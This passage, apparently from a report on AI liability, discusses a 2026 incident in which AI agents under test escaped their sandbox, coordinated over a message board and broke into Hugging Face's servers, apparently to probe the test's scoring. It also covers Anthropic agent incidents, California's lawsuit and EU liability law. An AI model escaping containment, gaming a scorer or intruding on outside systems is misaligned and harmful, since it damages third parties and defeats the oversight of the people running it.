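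Smirks and Pangs had no part in the earlier harm, but once it runs the app, it will be best able to make the app safer. It should therefore have to meet the states' safety conditions even if it owes no compensation. Google is a better candidate to help pay. In 2024 it rehired the founders and dozens of their colleagues in a deal worth $2.7 billion, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Google gained from the business and can easily afford to contribute. Both are among the links in Miller's theory, but neither would make Google legally liable to a family that has not settled. Such a family would have to prove that Google itself did something wrong, such as knowingly helping to build a dangerous app.

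The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. The judge could still write the states' conditions into the order approving the sale to Smirks and Pangs. This would bind the new owner without anyone first having to prove what the previous owner deserved.

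## AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Unlike the chatbots that families sued over, these agents were not a product that a company had released on purpose. OpenAI says no human directed the attack. If so, this is one of the closest real cases to a harm that nobody chose.

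### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Agents that were stuck found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages.

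About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

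Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets. The damage was fairly limited, but agents with the same access to a hospital's computers could have done far more harm.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported.

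Some of OpenAI's agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in their written reasoning, but the attack went ahead. A human hacker who wrote that would have admitted to knowing better. The same words from an AI agent are weaker evidence that it deserves blame, because a model can apply a rule about authorisation without caring about the people the rule protects. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. It isolated the model that led the attack and changed its training methods, which is a sensible response to a dangerous product whether or not the product can be guilty.

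### Blame for the attack and blame for the precautions

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue seems to be right, so nobody at OpenAI deserves the blame a human hacker would. But people decided how to run the test, and they had several warnings that agents were escaping from it. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios's.

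| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
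| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not uncover the activity until an alert on 19 July |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He said OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

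OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that it is judging them with hindsight. That is a fair defence against the charge that it should have predicted an attack by 700 cooperating agents on this particular company. But even without hindsight, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would get out and interfere with somebody's computers, because staff had already seen agents reach the internet and the test was meant to measure how good they were at breaking into things.

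The company also says the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This resembles Tesla's argument that it followed industry standards. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta show that containing capable agents is hard, but they may also show that several laboratories were careless at the same time. OpenAI's blame depends mostly on what its own staff had seen by the end of June, which other companies' failures don't change.

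A better defence is that a laboratory has to remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do. If the model refuses every request to attack a computer, the laboratory learns little about its abilities. This justifies testing the model without its usual restrictions, but it also makes the barrier between the test and outside systems more important.

On the public evidence, OpenAI was negligent. The blame seems to belong more to the company than to any one employee, because the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the July outage did not have the same information. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June made a bad decision, but they may not have known about May. It would be unfair to make them a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame for the company's failure to route warnings to the right people.

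In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If managers understood the danger and went ahead to save time, they were reckless and deserve considerably more blame than if they had not understood it. But the security team rebuilt the service before the tests resumed, which is some evidence that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. Internal messages from early July could settle what managers knew.

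Suppose an engineer at a laboratory told a model it was in a simulation but forgot to check that the test had no connection to the internet, and the model broke into a real company. The engineer would deserve criticism for ordinary carelessness, but much less than a manager who had seen agents escape and carried on.

### What California wants from OpenAI

California accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of being a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the community shares. Neither claim depends on showing that anyone deserves to suffer. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

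The state also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

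Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its safeguards were strong while ignoring its own policies. This would be a separate wrong, and easier to judge than the attack, because a company can check whether its statements about safety are true even if it may be unable to predict what its agents will do. OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July. That addresses some of the complaint about secrecy after the attack, but not the claim that OpenAI misled people beforehand.

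### How long the victims waited

Hugging Face learned of the break-in from its own security team. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

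Other victims may have waited longer to be told. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI revealed that the agents had breached several other services only on 28 July, after further reporting by Reuters (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*).

Anthropic was slower to report another case, in which one of its research agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic told the governments involved months later. It seems to have found the incidents only when it searched old logs.

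These delays differ from Cruise's silence about its taxi because Cruise's staff already knew what had happened, whereas OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of finding out. For most of the delay, OpenAI's fault was poor monitoring. That is still serious, because a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't ask the attacker what was taken. A larger doubt is whether OpenAI disclosed enough about the incidents it did know about. According to the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to California. Some of the rest may have been trivial or affected nobody outside the company, but outsiders can't judge that without a description of each.

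### Who got to ask the questions

Delangue called for "radical transparency" in response to the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and let outsiders examine part of the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to help analyse the transcripts.

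OpenAI had described the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online, but METR showed that the agents were trying more to deceive the scoring system than to find solutions. Engineers need to know the difference because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent from trying to deceive the scoring system.

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, excluded its own response and planned repairs, and kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could therefore explain why the agents attacked, but not why OpenAI's staff had missed the warnings in May. METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions,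 although it stands by its conclusions. Accident inspectors with legal powers would not face this conflict, because they would not need a company's invitation to investigate.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. Those instructions matter for blame because telling an agent to solve a task by any means available is more careless than telling it to stop if the task seems impossible, even if neither instruction mentions Hugging Face.

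METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests first doing a narrower one to establish the basic facts. This order would suit victims, who need to know quickly what happened to their data but can wait longer to learn why.

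Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of California on 30 September. In his complaint, he says the company replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave far more to researchers it had invited than to a state that might sue it. Air accident investigators try to avoid this problem by keeping their work separate from lawsuits. The risk of a lawsuit does not excuse OpenAI, because the state represents people who never agreed to let the company choose who questions it.

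### An order to disclose and repair

After Anthropic revealed the visa and police incidents in October, the White House ordered it and other leading AI companies to disclose any known incidents immediately and to help affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on these companies.

The order gives the laboratories a remedial responsibility whether or not they were at fault. This makes sense because only they have the logs. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords without OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI to say what the agents had copied and where they had put it. Agents running one of OpenAI's models had copied some private test data into a public dataset. In the police case, repair might only require telling the detectives that the tip was false, although they had already marked it as spam.

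A requirement to report only "known" incidents lets a company avoid disclosure by never searching its logs. Anthropic did search, which led to embarrassing headlines and a government order. Unless regulators also require companies to search, the company that searches most carefully may appear the most dangerous because it reports the most incidents.

### Strict liability for AI laboratories

The break-ins have also strengthened calls to make laboratories pay for such harm even when they were careful. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. He argues that AI developers themselves say models are getting better at breaking into computers and safeguards will always be imperfect. Under this rule, judges and juries would not have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

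The OpenAI case, which Porcaro calls "a perfect example", illustrates negligence better than it illustrates the need for strict liability. OpenAI tested a dangerous model with few safeguards and missed repeated warnings, so a victim might win a negligence claim. Strict liability would matter more if a laboratory had built an excellent barrier, watched it constantly and still lost control of an agent. As in the careful-lorry case, the laboratory would have taken care, but Hugging Face would still have the same cleanup to do.

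Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm, not to stolen data or financial loss. State legislatures could extend it, but they would also have to decide which uses of AI are abnormally dangerous. He suggests that a company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the whole harm. That seems too broad if it covers a shop that uses an agent to answer emails. A rule limited to testing or running models with strong hacking abilities would fit the comparison with explosives better, because few organisations do that and the danger falls mostly on outsiders.

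Several US senators from both parties have pushed for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for "misuse", according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That term describes the Hugging Face attack poorly, since nobody was using the agents to attack Hugging Face. Criminal liability also raises the question of desert again. It is fair to make a careful laboratory pay for the damage its agent does, but not to convict its managers as if they had been culpable.

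The Trump administration opposes shielding laboratories from liability, which is different from making them strictly liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the government would not give laboratories a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open models is serious because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor or recall the copies, and it might stop publishing if it had to pay for everything that strangers did with them. Universities and small companies would then lose free tools, and the largest laboratories would have fewer competitors. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has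 warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open models. If he is right, exempting those models from strict liability would leave many victims uncompensated. Porcaro's version would burden publishers less because it focuses on whoever hosts or uses the model, but that person may be anonymous or have no money.

Whether strict liability would deter a laboratory depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a safer test environment would delay a new model and cost the laboratory $50 million. It would eliminate a 10% chance of a break-in that does $20 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $500 billion.

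| | Expected harm | What a laboratory with $30 billion expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary break-in | $2 million | $2 million |
| Catastrophe | $500 million | $30 million |
| Total | $502 million | $32 million |

The safer environment's benefit to society is ten times its cost, but the laboratory would save money by going without it. Almost all the expected harm comes from a disaster that the laboratory could not pay for, and probably no insurer could either. Regulators would therefore still need the power to stop a dangerous test before anyone was hurt.

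The third objection is that if a laboratory had to pay for its customers' mistakes, it might prefer to run their businesses itself, because it could control the risk and keep the profit. That might make some services safer, but it would also give a few companies even more power.

The law remains unsettled. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September OpenAI already faced one lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question. Porcaro expects somebody to try his argument in court and accepts that it may fail. California's case is unlikely to settle who pays when a laboratory has taken every reasonable precaution and its agents still escape. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring dangers it knew about, so the court could rule for California without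 deciding that question.

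## European Union rules on liability for AI

The European Union (EU) has gone further than the United States towards settling who pays when an AI product injures someone and nobody was careless. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed two directives on the subject. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. The revised Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025, and some members of the European Parliament now want it back.

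### Fault or defect

The AI Liability Directive would still have required victims to show that somebody was at fault, but it would have made their case easier to prove. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, a legal category that includes software for credit scoring and hiring. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty in question.

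The court could also have presumed a causal link between the fault and the system's output. Suppose a bank skips a legally required check of its training data, and its software then rejects a creditworthy loan applicant. She would have had to prove that the bank skipped the check and that the rejection cost her money. The court could then have presumed that the skipped check led to the rejection, unless the bank showed otherwise. That link is the hardest part for her to prove because it depends on how the model works internally.

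Under the Product Liability Directive, fault does not matter. The victim has to show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show | Fault | A defect |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Which losses count | Any that national law compensates | Death, injury, and damage to property or data |
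| Who might pay | Anyone at fault, including a careless deployer | Mainly manufacturers and importers |
| Does taking care protect the company? | Yes | No |

The AI Liability Directive would not have helped the family in the careful-lorry case, because everyone took care, but they might win under the Product Liability Directive. If one firm's AI agent damaged another company's computers, that company could have relied only on the AI Liability Directive.

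### What counts as a product and who must pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Article 4 lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Article 2 exempts free, open-source software shared outside a business, but a company that builds such software into the lorries it sells is liable for the software's defects.

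Article 8 lists who is liable, starting with the manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. A shop can become liable if nobody else in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name its supplier within a month. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

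If several companies are liable, Article 12 lets the victim collect the full amount from any of them. This protects victims better than the Florida rule in the Tesla case, which left the injured to bear any part of the driver's share that he could not pay.

A business that only uses AI does not become a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The same applies to a haulage firm that buys a driverless lorry, even though the firm decides where and when the lorry runs. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue careless deployers, and the new product rules have no equivalent provision.

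### Which losses count

Article 6 covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. The new rules no longer exclude the first €500 of property damage or let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries.

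Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under these rules. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. A pedestrian who misses work because she was injured in a crash can claim her lost wages, but a customer whose AI agent makes a bad investment cannot claim the money he lost. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves an agent's losses with the customer.

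### When a system that learns is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, its cybersecurity, and the needs of its intended users. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse in concentration or by the predictable behaviour of children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use would therefore probably carry little weight in a European product claim.

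The recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide judges but create no duties, add that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer should therefore pay even if the unpredictability leaves nobody to blame, as Matthias argued it can.

It is still unclear how safe people are entitled to expect an AI system to be. Suppose driverless lorries kill one person for every 200 million kilometres they travel and human drivers kill one for every 100 million, but a driverless lorry hits a pedestrian whom any competent driver would have seen. The software could be judged by its overall record, which is safer than that of human drivers, or by this failure, which makes it look defective. The second seems to me the better reading of the rules, since a brake that fails once is defective even if that model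 of brake fails less often than its rivals. But that reading would make manufacturers pay for nearly every accident that a human would have avoided, and they will surely oppose it.

### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present technical material in an easily understandable form. A bereaved family could therefore obtain a readable summary of the lorry's night tests instead of a million lines of logs.

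Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the victim but lets courts presume some of what the victim must prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
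- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure and the victim shows that the point in question is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI because a victim can show, without explaining how a model works, that proof would be too difficult.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that the directive does not define terms such as "excessive difficulty", and that Sweden regards the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof. Sweden's view overstates the effect of at least the last presumption, since a victim who cannot show that a defect is likely still loses. The presumptions will still make a large difference in countries whose courts normally demand near certainty.

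### Defences and time limits

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer that updates a lorry's software after sale therefore remains liable for defects caused by those updates.

The development risk defence is more controversial. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The relevant time can include the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If, a year after release, a researcher publishes a way to detect the lorry's weakness, the developer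 may lose the defence.

Under Article 13, a court can reduce the payment if the victim was also at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification.

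### The start date and the national laws

The new EU product liability rules cover products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and a correction moved the start a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules still govern products put on the market before then, so courts will use both sets for about ten years.

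Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the necessary laws by late summer, according to a count by Reed Smith. Twelve other member states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. That brings the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Austria had published only a ministry's draft by 4 December.

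If a member state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a victim there cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

Member states generally may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive, but some differences remain. Finland plans to keep excluding the development risk defence, while Germany retains it for most products. Inside Privacy reports that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm. The EU's highest court may have to decide whether differences like this are allowed.

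### A crash victim's claim

Suppose that the careful-lorry case happens in Germany in 2027 and the pedestrian's family claims €800,000.

1. The integrator first sold the lorry in January 2027, so the new rules apply.
2. The family can sue the integrator as the lorry's manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a component.
3. Death counts as damage. The family can claim funeral costs and lost support, and German law decides how much they receive for grief.
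4. The court orders the developer to disclose its night tests. These show that the software sometimes mistakes pedestrians in dark clothes for shadows, which makes a defect likely.
5. Hitting a pedestrian is typical of that defect, so if the court finds the lorry defective, it presumes causation.
6. The developer tries to prove that nobody could have discovered the weakness. Its own test results make this hard.

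The family would probably win, and could collect the full €800,000 from the integrator even if the developer had gone bankrupt. They would probably lose if no human or machine could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, because the lorry would then be as safe as anyone could expect. If the weakness had been impossible to discover, they could lose in Germany but win in Finland.

The family might not need this claim. German law already makes the keeper of a vehicle liable without fault for most injuries it causes, and the keeper must carry insurance. As in Britain, the insurer could pay the family and then recover the money from the manufacturers, here under the Product Liability Directive.

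### A refused borrower's claim

A European lender's software wrongly refuses to refinance a woman's €30,000 loan, so she borrows elsewhere and pays €300 more in the first year. Her product liability claim fails under Article 6 because she has lost only money. It would fail even if she could prove that the software discriminated against her. If the refusal contributed to diagnosed depression, Article 6 would cover that harm, but she would struggle to show that refusing people makes credit software unsafe.

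She can also use her right to an explanation under data protection law, and claim compensation if the lender harmed her by breaking that law. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in services such as lending. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to disprove it, but she may need data on other applicants to establish those facts.

The AI Liability Directive was designed for claims like hers. It would have allowed the court to order the lender to disclose its checks for bias and, if the lender had skipped a required check, to presume that this led to the refusal. She would still have needed a national law that compensates her kind of loss, and a lawyer willing to take a case worth €300.

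### A harmed chatbot user's claim

A 16-year-old spends months talking to an American company's free companion chatbot, which praises her for skipping meals. A doctor later diagnoses her with an eating disorder. The app launched in 2025, but the company replaced its model in February 2027.

Her parents, suing on her behalf, first have to show that the new rules cover the app. They could argue that the new model was a substantial modification, which generally requires a change that the company's original risk assessment did not foresee and that increases the danger. If they fail, the 1985 rules apply, and they may have to argue that software is a product.

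The company will probably argue that the chatbot's words caused the harm and that words are information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column contained advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The chatbot differs from a newspaper because it is software that produces a new reply for each user and can adapt to what she has told it. A court could reasonably treat its encouragement as the behavior of a badly designed product, an approach similar to Judge Conway's on design defects in Garcia's case.

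If the parents succeed on this point, the rules favour them. The rules cover the app even though it was free, because the company supplied it as a business. A diagnosed eating disorder counts as damage, though ordinary distress would not. The court must consider how children can be expected to use the app, and a notice telling users to consult a doctor would not be enough.

Causation remains difficult to prove, since the company may show that the girl was ill before she downloaded the app. The parents could rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, but they would still have to show that the defect was a likely cause. The presumption would therefore not help the families in the earlier example, where the missing safeguard would have saved only a quarter of the users who died.

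### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that a directive would have led to different rules in different countries. That is a weak reason to drop this proposal in particular, because the Product Liability Directive has the same problem.

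Axel Voss, the German centre-right member guiding the proposal through Parliament, objected that withdrawing it would leave legal uncertainty that benefited large technology companies. Consumer and digital rights groups also objected, because victims would still have to prove fault without the help the proposal offered.

The debate reopened in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) that several members of Parliament see a gap in the law when large companies run experiments that harm people or European businesses. Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

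Parliament debated the issue in October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and she wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

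Kokalari's argument is more about preventing harm than paying for it. The AI Act can lead to fines, but fines do not compensate victims. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new product rules, and rulings under them would show where victims still lose.

Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because from 9 December AI software that injures a consumer will be in much the same legal position as the charger. The remaining gaps are lost money, discrimination, harm to businesses and accidents during testing. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. This defence would probably protect a laboratory whose agent escaped from a test.

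Reviving the old proposal unchanged would do little about such escapes. It required fault, so it would not help people harmed by a laboratory that had taken care. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a research model may not count as one. It would do more for people refused loans. Lawmakers worried mainly about agents need a different law, perhaps closer to the one Sam Altman has suggested for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

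### Incident reports under the AI Act

A company can pay a victim without telling anyone else about the danger, but Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the developers, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

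The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This last rule is valuable because a developer could otherwise destroy the best evidence by updating its software.

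Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, which makes it harder for providers to avoid reporting by not searching the logs.

The duty to report under Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment (listed among the postponed categories in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The duty to report will therefore have little practical effect until those rules start. One reason for the delay was that the necessary technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

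Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that keeps using an old credit model could avoid the duty for years. Road vehicles are mostly outside these rules, because the EU regulates them under separate legislation.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Uuk says that the Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how they comply with the Act. It is less clear how far the duty covers models still in testing, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test.

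### What the rules leave out

None of these instruments is designed to give people the blame they deserve. They deal with the other three concepts to different degrees.

| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive, if adopted | AI Act incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert-based blame | No | No, although it required fault | No |
| Liability | Yes, for defects | Yes, for fault | No |
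| Answerability | Partly, through evidence in court | Partly, through evidence in court | Partly, to regulators |
| Remedial responsibility | Only by making unsafe products costly | Only by making carelessness costly | Yes, through corrective action |

National criminal law still governs the punishment of individuals. The EU rules provide only weak answerability, because a family that receives test results in a lawsuit may never hear anyone defend the decision to release the software. Incident reports go to the authorities, and the AI Act does not require the company to send one to the family.

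Liability is harder still to establish when several AI agents cause harm together. Suppose a man buys two household agents from different companies. When electricity prices are high, one turns down his heating and the other sells power from his home battery. On a freezing night the price rises, and both agents work as designed. A power cut then leaves him with no heating and an empty battery, and he ends up in hospital with hypothermia.

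If the makers should have foreseen this combination, a court could find one or both products defective, and he could recover full compensation from either company. If they could not have foreseen it, there may be no defect in either product, in which case nobody owes him anything under the directive. The presumptions would not help much, because he would still have to show that a particular product was likely to be defective, and each agent would appear to be working normally in its company's logs.

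The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems "where relevant", but these household agents are probably not high-risk. Each company could investigate its own agent and find nothing wrong, and nobody would be responsible for examining the two together. Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive mentions national funds for victims who cannot get compensation from anyone liable, but it describes them as being for people injured by defective products, so he might not qualify for those either.
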